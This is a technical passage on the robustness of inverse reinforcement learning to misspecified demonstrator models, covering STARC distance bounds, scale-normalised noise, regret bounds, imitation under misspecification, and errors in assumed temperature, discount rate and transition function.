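We can set the maximum on the reward's ordinary length, because a canonical reward is never longer than the reward it comes from. The minimum, as we saw, has to apply to the length of the canonical reward. Rewards with an ordinary length of exactly 1 also form a compact set, but the proof fails for them because the STARC distance jumps at trivial rewards. If we bring the earlier pair (0.717, 0.697) and (0.697, 0.717) closer together while keeping their length at 1, their STARC distance stays at 1 until they meet at (0.707, 0.707), where it drops to 0. The pairs that are at least ε apart therefore don't form a closed set, and the distance between their policies can be arbitrarily close to zero.

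Many natural restrictions on the reward function don't help with this problem. For example, Skalse and Abate suggest allowing only sparse rewards, which are zero on most transitions, but if R is sparse, so are 0.001R and −0.001R. Allowing only rewards that depend on just the state and action fails for the same reason.

A smaller admissible set never makes separation harder, since there are fewer pairs to check. But restricting the set can remove robustness to a particular wrong model even when the two models still differ, although Skalse and Abate state otherwise. Suppose that f(R₁) = π₁, f(R₂) = g(R₁) = π₂, and R₁ and R₂ are close. If we exclude R₂, f may no longer produce π₂, and it then fails the requirement that it can produce every policy g does.

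The bounds must also hold for the demonstrator's true reward. Suppose we assume reward lengths from 1 to 2, but the true reward is 0.01 × (1, 0, −1), which gives probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. A learner that picks the nearest admissible policy will report a clear preference, and a change of less than 0.01 in the observed policy can determine which preference it reports. But every admissible reward predicts a policy at least 0.24 away from the observed one, so a learner that checks the fit can discover that the assumption is wrong.

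### Noise that grows with the stakes

The other option is to change the model. Suppose the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann-rational policy for c(R)/‖c(R)‖, the canonical reward scaled to length one, and chooses at random if R is trivial. This is the same as using the original reward with an inverse temperature of β/‖c(R)‖, so a demonstrator whose rewards are ten times as large has ten times as much noise in their valuations.

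With β = 1.41, the reward R = (1, 0, −1) again gives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do 0.01R and 100R. The reward −R gives the same probabilities in reverse order, as does any positive multiple of it. The policies for 0.01R and −0.01R are therefore 0.81 apart, compared with about 0.01 under the ordinary model.

This scale-normalised model is separating for every ε > 0 with all rewards admissible. The scaled rewards are zero and every canonical reward of length one, and they form a compact set. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between two scaled rewards, so it is continuous on this set. The Boltzmann-rational policy is also continuous on the set, and no two rewards in it have the same policy. By the same argument as before, the smallest policy distance among pairs at least ε apart is therefore positive. In the three-action case with β = 1.41 and ε = 0.1,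 δ can be as large as 0.037.

The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the model is discontinuous at trivial rewards. As t shrinks towards 0, the policy for the reward t(1, 0, −1) keeps the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, but at t = 0 all three jump to one third.

δ still depends on β. It falls to 0.0064 when β = 0.1, because every demonstrator is nearly random, and to 0.000011 when β = 10, because the worse actions are very rare.

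The model also produces far fewer policies. With three actions, the possible policies fill a triangle, but this model can produce only those on a closed curve around the middle, plus the middle itself. A policy estimated from data will almost never lie on the curve, so the learner has to choose the nearest policy that the model can produce. This halves the policy error it can tolerate.

Much of this robustness comes from the demonstrator rather than the learner's assumptions. An ordinary Boltzmann-rational learner assumes the wrong temperature for such a demonstrator, but this affects only the scale of the inferred reward. A small enough policy error still leads to only a small error in its inferred reward, unless the demonstrator is completely indifferent. In that case, the ordinary learner treats any slight imbalance between the actions as a preference, while a learner with the scale-normalised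 model infers indifference.

If the demonstrator's noise does not grow with the stakes, the scale-normalised learner makes different mistakes. When the true reward is 0.01 × (1, 0, −1), the demonstrator takes the three actions with probabilities 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, and the learner infers that the demonstrator is indifferent. The STARC error is 0.5, but the actions' rewards differ by at most 0.02 per step. When the true reward is 10 × (1, 0, −1), the demonstrator almost always takes the first action, and the learner infers that the other two are about equally bad. The STARC error is only 0.26, but the rewards of those two actions differ by 10 per step.

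### Is scale invariance natural?

Skalse and Abate proved that a continuous behavioural model gives every reward the same policy if it is scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the policy. If f(R) is the policy for reward R, then f(tR) = f(R) for every positive t. As t shrinks to zero, tR approaches the zero reward, so f(R) = f(0) by continuity. Such a model is useless for inference because its policy does not depend on the reward. A scale-invariant model can be informative only if it is discontinuous somewhere, as the scale-normalised model is.

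They also consider a continuous compromise, which depends on scale only near the zero reward, and call it "somewhat unnatural". A simple example divides the canonical reward by its length if that length is at least m, and by m otherwise. Noise then grows with the stakes above m, while below m the demonstrator's choices gradually become random as the length falls to zero.

This model is continuous, so the impossibility theorem applies to it when every reward is admissible. But if we know that the canonical reward has length at least m, which rules out a nearly indifferent demonstrator, the model coincides with the scale-normalised model and is separating for every ε > 0. We don't need to assume a maximum length.

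### How people adapt to the range of values

Whether such a model is unnatural depends on how people choose, and several lines of research suggest that they do rescale values. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) build on recordings from primates, in which brain activity represents an option's value relative to the other options. In their model, a chooser divides each value by a factor that depends on the whole set of options, adds random error, and takes the option with the highest total. In economics, *Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2011) proposed a model of risky choice in which the amount of noise varies. In one dataset, it explained and predicted choices at least as well as other models of random choice.

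It matters which rescaling rule people follow. In its simplest form, divisive normalisation divides each value by the sum of all the values. Range normalisation uses the lowest and highest values instead:

(R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min)

Adding a constant to every value doesn't affect range normalisation. The separation proof also works if we scale by the gap between the best and worst returns instead of by length, because Skalse and Abate show that this gap is a valid measure of the size of a canonical reward. Divisive normalisation, however, turns the values 1001, 1000 and 999 into 0.3337, 0.3333 and 0.3330. The opposite preferences, 999, 1000 and 1001, also give three nearly equal values, so both again lead to nearly indifferent behaviour and the model is not separating.

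Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, ran an experiment to distinguish the two rules. Fifty people played online for money and learned the payoffs of ten options, arranged in four sets. Average payoffs ranged from 14 to 50 points in the narrow sets and from 14 to 86 in the wide sets. Each set had two or three options, and in the sets with three, the third option's average payoff was halfway between the other two. After every choice, participants saw what each option would have paid.

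With fixed noise, the wide sets should be easier than the narrow ones, because the best and worst options are 72 points apart instead of 36. Participants were about equally accurate in both (p = 0.48). This is only weak evidence for rescaling, because people who had learned the payoffs well would make few mistakes in either set.

In the second phase, participants chose between every possible pair of the ten options, without feedback, in 180 trials. They chose the 50-point option from the wide set less often than the 50-point options that had been the best in narrow sets. If people remembered payoffs without rescaling them, all the 50-point options would have been equally popular.

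The rescaling was incomplete, because participants still chose the 86-point options more often than the 50-point options that had been best in their sets, though by a much smaller margin than they would have without rescaling. Divisive normalisation also predicts that an option will seem less valuable if it came from a larger set, but the best options from the three-option sets were, if anything, more popular. Across eight experiments with 500 participants, Bavard and Palminteri rejected divisive normalisation in favour of range normalisation with a nonlinear adjustment for middling options.

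*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* develops a rival account, in which people add an internal reward, for instance for reaching a goal, instead of rescaling payoffs. The distinction affects what we can infer when stakes are low. If the internal reward goes only to the best option, and payoffs keep a fixed weight, a person with little at stake will still clearly prefer the best option but will choose the others almost equally often. The policies for t(1, 0, −1) and t(1, −1, 0) then become indistinguishable as t shrinks, so the model is not separating for ε below 0.5.

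Results from monkeys are also mixed. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* reports that how sharply monkeys distinguish between options depends on how widely recent values have varied. On average, the animals adapted as the theory predicts, but the effect varied considerably in size and even direction.

These findings suggest that Skalse and Abate's remark is too dismissive, at least for moderate stakes. They give much weaker support to the scale-normalised model itself, because the ranges in the human experiment differ by a factor of two, whereas under the model behaviour stays the same even when the stakes fall by a factor of a thousand.

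A more serious problem is that the scale-normalised model divides every reward in the environment by the same number, whereas people seem to adapt to the options in front of them. Suppose someone chooses between two meals as often as between two holidays. Under one reward function, the better meal is worth 0.2 more than the other and the better holiday 20 more. Under a second, the two differences are swapped. If the person fully rescales each choice separately, they behave identically under both, although the reward functions are 0.70 apart under STARC. Their behaviour clearly shows which meal and which holiday they prefer, but not which choice matters more. The incomplete rescaling in the experiment leaves some evidence of this.

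Adaptation can be fast. In *Adaptive coding occurs in object categorization*, people sorting blends of faces and houses adapted to a new range within blocks of about 80 trials. A record of behaviour that spans several changes of range may therefore mix several scales.

### Finite sets of rewards

If only finitely many rewards are admissible, the two noisy models are separating for every ε, including 0, because there are only finitely many pairs to check and rewards that rank policies differently always produce different policies. No minimum or maximum length is necessary. The optimality model is also separating if no two admissible rewards with different rankings have the same optimal actions.

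For example, suppose each of three actions has a reward of −1, 0 or 1. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, any two of these reward functions that rank policies differently produce policies at least 0.15 apart. The closest are (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 0). A learner that picks the reward function whose policy is nearest to the observed one therefore gets the whole ranking right if the error in the observed policy is below 0.077.

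The drawback is that the true reward has to be on the list. If it is (1, 0, −5), the policy is (0.730, 0.268, 0.002), and the nearest reward on the list is (1, 0, −1). The learner seriously underestimates how bad the third action is, and the STARC error is 0.18 even if it observes the policy perfectly. A longer list reduces this error but usually brings the policies closer together, so the learner can tolerate less policy error.

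### Priors that make near-indifference unlikely

If we think near-indifference is unlikely but cannot rule it out, we can use the probabilistic version of robustness that Skalse and Abate describe. It requires only a set of rewards that very probably contains the true one.

Together with the result on bounded lengths, this gives a guarantee for any prior that assigns trivial rewards zero probability. Under such a prior, the probability that the canonical reward has a length between 1/n and n approaches 1 as n grows, so some n covers at least 95% of the probability, a larger n covers at least 99%, and so on. Both noisy models are separating between any such bounds. So for any ε > 0 and any chance of failure above zero, the learner can tolerate some positive policy error.

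If the values of the three actions are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the canonical reward has a length between 0.22 and 2.72 with probability 95%. For ε = 0.1 and β = 1, δ is then about 0.013. A learner that picks the nearest admissible policy will infer a reward within 0.1 of the true one with probability at least 95%, as long as the policy error is at most 0.006. Reducing the chance of failure to 0.1% requires a policy error of at most about 0.001.

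This guarantee depends on how well the prior fits the people being observed. A prior based on people who care which action they take fits poorly when shoppers are choosing between almost identical brands.

Even with the right prior, the 95% figure is an average over all the demonstrators the learner might meet, and it doesn't apply to each of them once the learner has seen how they behave. A demonstrator whose three probabilities are all close to one third probably belongs to the 5% that the guarantee leaves out, so the chance of a large error for that demonstrator may be far higher than 5%.

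## When only the final policy matters

The STARC distance is small only if the inferred reward ranks almost all policies correctly. Someone who wants a robot to do one job in one place needs less. They compute the optimal policy for the inferred reward and run it in the environment where the demonstrations took place. They care about its regret, the return it loses under the true reward compared with the best possible policy. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopts this goal on the grounds that nobody can hope to recover the expert's reward perfectly. An error in the reward of a hard-to-reach state, for example, has little effect on how well the final policy performs.

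### The most common action

Skalse and Abate proved that a learner assuming Boltzmann rationality recovers exactly the optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often. If several actions are optimal, the demonstrator must take them equally often. Under their definition, the learner is not robust to any other kind of demonstrator for this goal.

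Under the Boltzmann formula, more probable actions have higher values, so whatever β the learner assumes, the reward it infers makes the most common action in each state optimal. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward, so the learner always finds a reward that fits such a policy, even if the most common action is not the best one. The nonzero-probability requirement matters less in practice. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that never appears as one with a low probability.

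The frequencies of actions other than the best one can be badly wrong without affecting the final policy. Suppose a demonstrator with the reward (1, 0, −1) takes the three actions with probabilities 0.36, 0.30 and 0.34. The learner wrongly ranks the third action above the second, and the STARC error is 0.59. But it still infers that the first action is best, so the final policy loses no reward.

When the condition fails, optimising the inferred reward can do worse than copying the observed behaviour. Suppose a commuter's familiar route to work takes 30 minutes and a new one takes 20, but out of habit the commuter takes the familiar route 60% of the time. The learner wrongly infers that the familiar route is better, and more data only makes it more confident. Its optimal policy takes that route every day, so the trip always takes 30 minutes, while copying the commuter would give an average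 of 26.

The theorem does not distinguish this from a case where the new route is one second faster. We need a bound on the regret to tell a serious failure from a harmless one.

### A bound on the regret

Suppose the demonstrator is nearly Boltzmann-rational, meaning that each action's observed probability is within δ of the model's prediction for the true reward, where δ is less than 1/|A| and |A| is the number of actions. In some state s, let b be the most common action in the observed policy, p its observed probability, and a* an optimal action under the true reward.

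1. The observed probability of a* is at most p, because b is the most common action. The model's prediction for a* is therefore at most p + δ, and its prediction for b is at least p − δ.
2. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the logarithm of the ratio of these predictions is β times the difference in value. So V*(s) − Q*(s, b), the value lost by taking b once and acting optimally afterwards, is at most log((p + δ)/(p − δ))/β.
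3. The most common of |A| actions has a probability of at least 1/|A|. The limit in step 2 is largest when p is smallest, so the loss is at most log((1 + |A|δ)/(1 − |A|δ))/β.
4. The final policy may lose this much at every step. With discounting, the losses add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) times the loss at one step.

This gives

regret ≤ log((1 + |A|δ)/(1 − |A|δ)) / (β(1 − γ))

Step 4 uses the performance difference lemma, which expresses the gap between two policies' returns as a sum of one-step advantages. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002) and point to an earlier version from 1960. In this case it says that the regret is the expected value of

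Σ γᵗ(V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t))

along the path that the final policy takes. To see why, replace Q*(s_t, a_t) with the expected value of the reward plus γV*(s_{t+1}). All the V* terms then cancel except V*(s₀), which is the best possible return, and what remains is V*(s₀) minus the return the policy actually gets.

With four actions, δ = 0.01, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.80. If rewards run from −1 to 1, returns can differ by as much as 20, so a regret of 0.80 would be 4% of that range. For small δ, the bound is roughly 2|A|δ/(β(1 − γ)), so halving the policy error roughly halves the bound. The guarantee requires a much smaller policy error when there are many actions. With 1,000 actions, the bound applies only if δ is below 0.001.

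The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose there is one state and the model predicts that the demonstrator takes four actions with probabilities 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, but the demonstrator takes them equally often. The learner infers that the actions are equally good and may always choose the last one, which loses log(0.26/0.24) = 0.08 per step, or 0.80 in total.

Most demonstrators leave more room for error. If the most common action in the observed policy is more probable than the next by over 2δ, it must be optimal, and the learner loses nothing in that state. With δ = 0.01, a loss is possible only in states where the probabilities of the two most common actions differ by at most 0.02, and the learner can identify these states from the observed policy.

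Unlike the bound on the STARC distance, this one doesn't depend on the probability of the rarest action. The learner's final policy never takes rare actions, so it doesn't matter how badly the learner misjudges them.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a regret bound for a different kind of learner, one that has some error in its estimated values and samples its actions from a softmax. The bound gets worse as the optimal policy's rarest action becomes rarer and as the temperature falls. A lower temperature hurts here because it turns the same error in the values into a larger change in behaviour. In the bound above, a lower temperature (a higher β) helps, because a given change in probability then corresponds to a smaller difference in value.

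### Regret and human values

The two error measures disagree most when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. If someone with the reward (0.01, −0.01) and β = 1 takes the first action 49.5% of the time instead of 50.5%, the learner infers the opposite preference, and the STARC error is 1. But the final policy loses only 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total when γ = 0.9. The bound allows a loss of 0.4, since each action's probability has changed by 0.01.

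Absolute regret therefore seems the more sensible measure, but it requires knowing β, and a learner can infer only the product of β and the reward from behaviour. Suppose a patient chooses between two treatments on a touchscreen. Their reward is (1, −1), but a severe tremor often makes them hit the wrong button, so β is 0.01. They too should choose the first treatment 50.5% of the time. If the observed figure is 49.5%, the learner makes the same mistake as before, and the patient loses 2 per step, or 20 in total. The learner can't tell from the choices alone whether it is observing this patient or someone who hardly cares which treatment they get.

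A learner that assumes β = 1 would report negligible regret for both people. The STARC error, which ignores scale, is 1 for both.

Absolute regret is therefore the better measure when separate evidence puts a lower limit on β. Such evidence might come from watching the same person choose between options whose stakes are already known, such as sums of money. In the four-action example, knowing that β is at least 0.1 limits the regret to 8.0. Without such evidence, the absolute bound is in unknown units, and a relative measure is safer. Even a reliable β doesn't help someone who wants to apply a person's values to new decisions, because they need to know how the person ranks the alternatives as well as which one comes first.

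### Stopping early

The guarantee covers only a policy that is fully optimal for the inferred reward in the original environment. If the transition probabilities change, the optimal policy for the inferred reward may no longer be good under the true reward.

Training often stops before the policy is optimal, and then the values of suboptimal actions matter. Suppose a safe action has a reward of 0 and a harmful one −100. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would almost never take the harmful action, but the real demonstrator takes it by accident 1% of the time. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann-rational model therefore infers that the harmful action is only 4.6 worse than the safe one.

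A fully trained agent would always choose the safe action and lose nothing. An agent that still takes the harmful action 1% of the time loses an average of 1 per step under the true reward, but only 0.046 under the inferred reward. Someone who saw the smaller figure might reasonably decide that further training wasn't worthwhile. For a given δ, this discrepancy can be arbitrarily large, because the behaviour would be the same if the harmful action's true reward were −1,000 or lower.

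### Why maximum entropy is different

A maximum-entropy demonstrator gives up some reward so that it can act more randomly later, so its most common action need not be optimal. In the earlier example with two rooms, one of the two actions in the second room gives a reward of 0 instead of 1. Suppose entering that room gives an extra reward of 0.1. Entering it is then optimal, but with α = 1 and γ = 0.9 the demonstrator still chooses the first room 56% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore infers that the first room is better.

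The maximum entropy assumption solves this problem when it holds exactly. But a learner that relies on it must account for rare actions, because the best action may be one of them. Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of the demonstrators from whom such a learner recovers the right optimal policies.

The regret bound above also has no equivalent here. Suppose an agent with α = 1 and γ = 0.9 makes a single choice between four doors. Three lead to a garden, where all four actions give a reward of 1 at every step. The fourth leads to a ledge, where one action gives 0.5 and the other three give −100. The agent stays in whichever place it enters. Measured from the choice of door, the best return is 9 from the garden and 4.5 from the ledge.

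In the garden, the agent can also act at random for ever without penalty, so it chooses the ledge only about once in 71 million times. If the observed probability is 0.00001 instead, the learner infers an additional reward of about 6.6 for going there. This exceeds the 4.5 that the agent loses by going to the ledge, so an agent following the optimal policy for the inferred reward goes there and loses half the available return. For a Boltzmann-rational learner facing a nearly Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the same policy error would cause a regret of at most 0.0008.

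### Imitating an expert the learner cannot match

Imitation learning also aims for a good final policy, but only one that matches the expert's, which is a lower target. In the three-action example, a perfect copy of the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator earns 0.575 per step, while the optimal policy for the inferred reward earns 1. However, the imitator avoids exaggerating the expert's habits, which the learner did in the commuter example.

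Imitation learning has its own form of misspecification, which arises when the learner cannot represent or carry out the expert's policy. For example, a humanoid robot may be unable to jump as high as the person it is copying, or a small model may be unable to reproduce a large one.

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which fits the probability of each of the expert's actions separately. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how behaviour cloning's error depends on the number of steps, H. The error is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the distribution of the learner's trajectories differs from that of the expert's. Earlier work had shown that the error need not grow with H if the policy class contains the expert. If it doesn't, behaviour cloning can have an error of order Hε² even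 when the best policy in the class has an error of ε².

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that the data contain enough information to keep the error within a constant factor of the best possible, however long the task. One method achieves this, but it takes too much computation to be practical. For any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, as behaviour cloning does, the factor grows at least in proportion to the task length H in the worst case. For a simple class of models, the same researchers proved that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

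An imitator that can practise in the environment has an advantage because it can find out which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) analyses methods that repeatedly choose the reward under which the expert most outperforms the learner, then train the learner on it. These rewards only expose weaknesses in the learner, so they need not resemble what the expert wants. Practice alone is not enough, since in the worst case the learner may need exponentially many queries in H.

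A condition on the policy class avoids this. For any reward under consideration, the class must contain a policy that improves on the current one almost as much as choosing the best action in each state would. If that policy's improvement falls short by ε, the loss due to misspecification is at most Hε. The expert's policy need not be in the class.

They also recommend that the learner practise from states that the best policy within its abilities would visit, since practising from states it can never reach is wasted effort. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze where a barrier blocks the expert's path.

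*Learning When to Stop* (2026) takes a more cautious approach by letting the learner stop partway through a task. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the best policy in the class becomes more likely to depart from the expert at some point.

Moulin and colleagues assume that the environment is simple enough for every policy's Q-function to be a weighted sum of d known features, but they assume nothing about the expert. Their algorithm looks for the Q-function that rates the expert's actions furthest above the learner's, then shifts the learner towards actions that this function rates highly. By the performance difference lemma, if no such function rates the expert's actions much higher than the learner's, the expert cannot be much better under the true reward. The amount of data needed grows with d, however complicated the expert is.

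Moulin and colleagues tested this in an environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and 7 features. Their algorithm did well with both a simple expert and a neural network trained to imitate it. Behaviour cloning did much worse with the neural network, even though its policy class contained that expert. They point out that the opposite case, a simple expert in a complicated environment, is not unusual, and that behaviour cloning should do better there.

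## Errors in the assumed temperature, discount rate and transition model

Besides the general form of the behavioural model, a learner has to assume a discount rate and a transition function to calculate Q-values, and a temperature to turn them into probabilities. When these parameters are wrong, the size of the change in the policy is a poor guide to the error in the inferred reward, unlike with the δ-perturbations discussed so far. A temperature that is wrong by a factor of five can change the policy a great deal and still leave the inferred ranking correct, while a discount rate that is wrong by 0.01 can reverse the ranking.

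### Temperature

Suppose a demonstrator with the reward (1, 0, −1) has β = 5, but the learner assumes β = 1. The demonstrator takes the three actions with probabilities 0.993, 0.0067 and 0.000045. This policy is 0.42 away from the one the learner would expect for that reward. The learner infers the reward (5, 0, −5), which ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so the STARC error is 0.

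Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann-rational learner is robust only to errors in β if the ranking must be exact. The demonstrator must also be Boltzmann-rational, with the discount rate and transition function that the learner assumes. Its β can be any positive number and may even depend on the reward, so people with strong preferences can be more or less careful than people with weak ones. The same holds for maximum causal entropy and its weight α, because the maximum causal entropy policy depends on R and α only through R/α.

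However, β must be the same in every state. Suppose a person makes one choice each morning and another each evening, and in both the better option is worth 1 more than the other. The person has β = 2 in the morning and β = 1 in the evening, when they are tired. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers that the morning choice matters twice as much as the evening one, which gives a STARC error of 0.16.

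Temperature errors can be tolerated because a ranking has one fewer dimension than a policy. Policies and canonical rewards have the same number of dimensions, but multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves its ranking unchanged. Skalse and Abate show that a continuous model cannot match policies to rankings one to one if it can produce every policy that gives all actions positive probability. In the three-action case, the policies that imply the ranking of (1, 0, −1) form a curve from near (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) to near (1, 0, 0). Changing β only moves the demonstrator's policy along this curve, so the inferred ranking stays the same.

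If we accept a STARC error of up to 0.1, the demonstrator may also act as if its canonical reward had changed by up to about 20% of its length.

A wrong temperature can still matter to someone who uses the learnt reward to train an agent that acts randomly itself. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the loss in reward plus entropy when such an agent follows the maximum-entropy policy for the inferred reward. If the expert's weight is α_E and the learner assumes α, the expert's own loss by this measure is at most

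(α/α_E − 1)² · V

where V is the variance in return caused by the expert's random choices, divided by α, in the environment where this is largest. The learner's loss includes a constant multiple of the expert's, and more data does not remove it. For a single choice with the reward (1, 0, −1) and α = 1, V is 0.42. An error of 10% in the ratio therefore costs the expert at most 0.004, and an error of 20% at most 0.017.

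The proof requires the mismatch to be small, and very small for long tasks. With the paper's experimental settings, where tasks last 100 steps, and reward parameters of length 1, the ratio would have to be within about 0.0005% of 1.

### Discount rate

Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, contrary to what they had expected in 2023. Their theorem covers every model whose policy stays the same under potential shaping, including all three standard models. If the learner's discount rate differs at all from the demonstrator's, such a model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, unless actions have no influence on the next state.

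They illustrate the mechanism with three states. From the first, an agent can go directly to the last or make a detour through the middle one. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, and consider three possible rewards for the detour:

| Reward function | First step of detour | Second step | Advantage of direct route, γ = 0.90 | Advantage, γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
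| R₂ | 900 | −1,000 | 1 | −9 |
| R₃ | −900 | 1,000 | 1 | 11 |

R₂ and R₃ differ from R₁ by shaping with Φ = 1,000 or −1,000 in the middle state. The shaping adds one term on entering that state and another, of opposite sign, on leaving it. The entry term has size 900 and the exit term has size 1,000. At γ = 0.90 they cancel, because the exit term is discounted to 0.90 × 1,000 = 900. If the rewards stay the same but γ is 0.89, the exit term is discounted to 890, which leaves a difference of 10.

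Suppose the demonstrator's discount rate is 0.89 and its reward is R₁. With β = 1, the demonstrator takes the direct route 73% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount rate of 0.90 finds that all three rewards fit this behaviour. It may therefore return R₂, which favours the detour at the demonstrator's discount rate. There is only one decision, so R₂ reverses the whole ranking and the STARC error is 1.

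Suppose the demonstrator's discount rate is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.89 and also ranks policies at that rate. The demonstrator behaves identically under R₂ and R₃, but at 0.89 these reward functions rank the two routes in opposite orders. Any reward function the learner returns is therefore at least 0.5 away from either R₂ or R₃.

The general proof uses a reward T that is trivial at one discount rate but not at the other. T and −T produce the same behaviour at the first rate, but the distance between them is 1 at the second.

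### Is a small discount error a small perturbation?

For any fixed reward function, a small enough discount error changes a noisy policy only slightly. If the direct route gave no reward and the detour gave a reward of 1 at its second step, lowering γ from 0.90 to 0.89 would reduce the probability of taking the detour from 0.711 to 0.709.

But a δ-perturbation must change the policy by at most δ for every admissible reward. Under R₂, the same change lowers the probability of the direct route from 0.73 to 0.0001. With larger rewards, the distance between the two policies can get arbitrarily close to 1.41, the maximum for a single decision. So when every reward is admissible, even a tiny discount error is not a δ-perturbation for any δ below 1.41.

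Bounding the rewards limits the effect of a discount error. If every reward in the three-state example is between −10 and 10, a discount error of 0.01 changes the comparison between the routes by at most 0.1, so it cannot reverse a preference stronger than that. More generally, if we set a maximum for the reward's ordinary length and a minimum for its canonical length, the noisy models are separating, and a small enough discount error is a δ-perturbation for whatever δ we need. A learner that picks the nearest admissible policy will then make only a small reward error. Setting the maximum on the canonical length instead would not be enough, since R₂ has the same canonical reward as R₁ at γ = 0.90.

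When the discount factor γ is close to 1, even a small error in its assumed value can cause a large error in the inferred reward. A person with γ = 0.98 values a reward of 1 at every step, for ever, as much as a single payment of 50. With γ = 0.99, the same stream would be worth 100. If the person is indifferent between the stream and the payment, a learner that assumes γ = 0.99 and correctly treats the reward as constant infers that the payment is worth 100 times the reward per step, when it is really worth 50 times.

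### Transition function

Errors in the assumed environment have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate proved that if a model's policy stays the same under S′-redistribution, no STARC error below 0.5 can be guaranteed when the assumed transition function is wrong, even by an arbitrarily small amount for one action in one state.

Their example is a grid whose edges wrap around. The learner believes that the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. In fact the grid is slippery, so an attempt to move right takes the agent right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability ⅓. The other three directions work the same way. These two reward functions fit the example:

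| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right | 0 | 3 |
| Left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally left | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, the expected reward under both reward functions is 1 for trying to move right, −1 for trying to move left, and 0 for trying to move up or down, so the demonstrator behaves identically under either. Without slipping, the first reward function favours moving right and the second favours moving left by the same amount, so the distance between them is 1.

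The smaller the error in the transition model, the larger the reward terms must be to cause the same error in expected reward. Suppose an action leads to state x with an assumed probability of 0.80 and otherwise to y. Under that assumption, adding 200 to the reward for x and subtracting 800 from the reward for y leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. If the true probability of x is 0.81, the same change raises the expected reward by 10.

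### How much depends on the learner's answer

These theorems count a model as failing if even one reward that fits the behaviour is far from the true reward. A learner can do much better than this worst case if it has a good rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

Under maximum causal entropy, the reward α log π fits the observed policy whatever discount rate and transition function the learner assumes. Its STARC error, measured with the demonstrator's actual discount rate and transition probabilities, is exactly 0, even if every parameter the learner assumed was wrong. The inferred advantages have the same property under the Boltzmann-rational model.

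Planning with the wrong parameters does not necessarily do harm. If a learner infers the reward under a Boltzmann-rational model with wrong parameters and then computes an optimal policy with those same parameters, the two errors cancel, and the policy chooses the demonstrator's most common action in each state. That action is optimal if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational.

These errors no longer cancel when someone uses the inferred reward to rank other policies at a different discount rate, or in an environment that works differently. For example, a government might observe consumers who discount the future heavily, then use the preferences it infers in plans that discount the future less. The negative theorems are therefore mainly a reason not to transfer an inferred reward to new conditions, and a weaker reason not to use it under the conditions in which the demonstrator acted.

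The counterexamples need shaping terms that are large compared with the rest of the reward, and a smaller parameter error requires a larger shaping term. In the three-state example, a discount error of 0.01 reverses the preference only if the shaping term exceeds 100 times the advantage of the direct route. Most everyday rewards don't have such large shaping terms, but loans do. R₂ describes someone who can borrow 900 now and must repay 1,000 at the next step. Whether this is a good deal depends on exactly how much they discount the future.

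### Simpler reward functions

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action, as many algorithms do, reduces the ambiguity. Redistribution on its own is then impossible, because the reward is the same for every next state. If actions also don't affect the next state, as with the operator and the alarm, a wrong transition function does no harm. The learner can be wrong about how often the alarm sounds and still infer the right ranking.

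In most environments, though, Skalse and Abate point out that shaping survives in a different form:

R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s)

The expectation depends on the transition probabilities, so an error in them still matters. Suppose a gamble leads to x with probability 0.80 and otherwise to y, and nothing else leads to x. With γ = 0.9, Φ(x) = 1,000 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, shaping adds 720 to the reward for gambling and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every action in x. When the agent gambles, the expected discounted value of that subtraction is 0.9 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 720, so the two changes cancel. If the true probability of reaching x is 0.81, the subtraction is worth 729 and shaping leaves a net loss of 9.

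Skalse and Abate also suggest that a discount error might be harmless if only one transition has a non-zero reward, on the grounds that the discount rate then does not affect which policies are optimal. This is true when each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, but not when outcomes involve chance.

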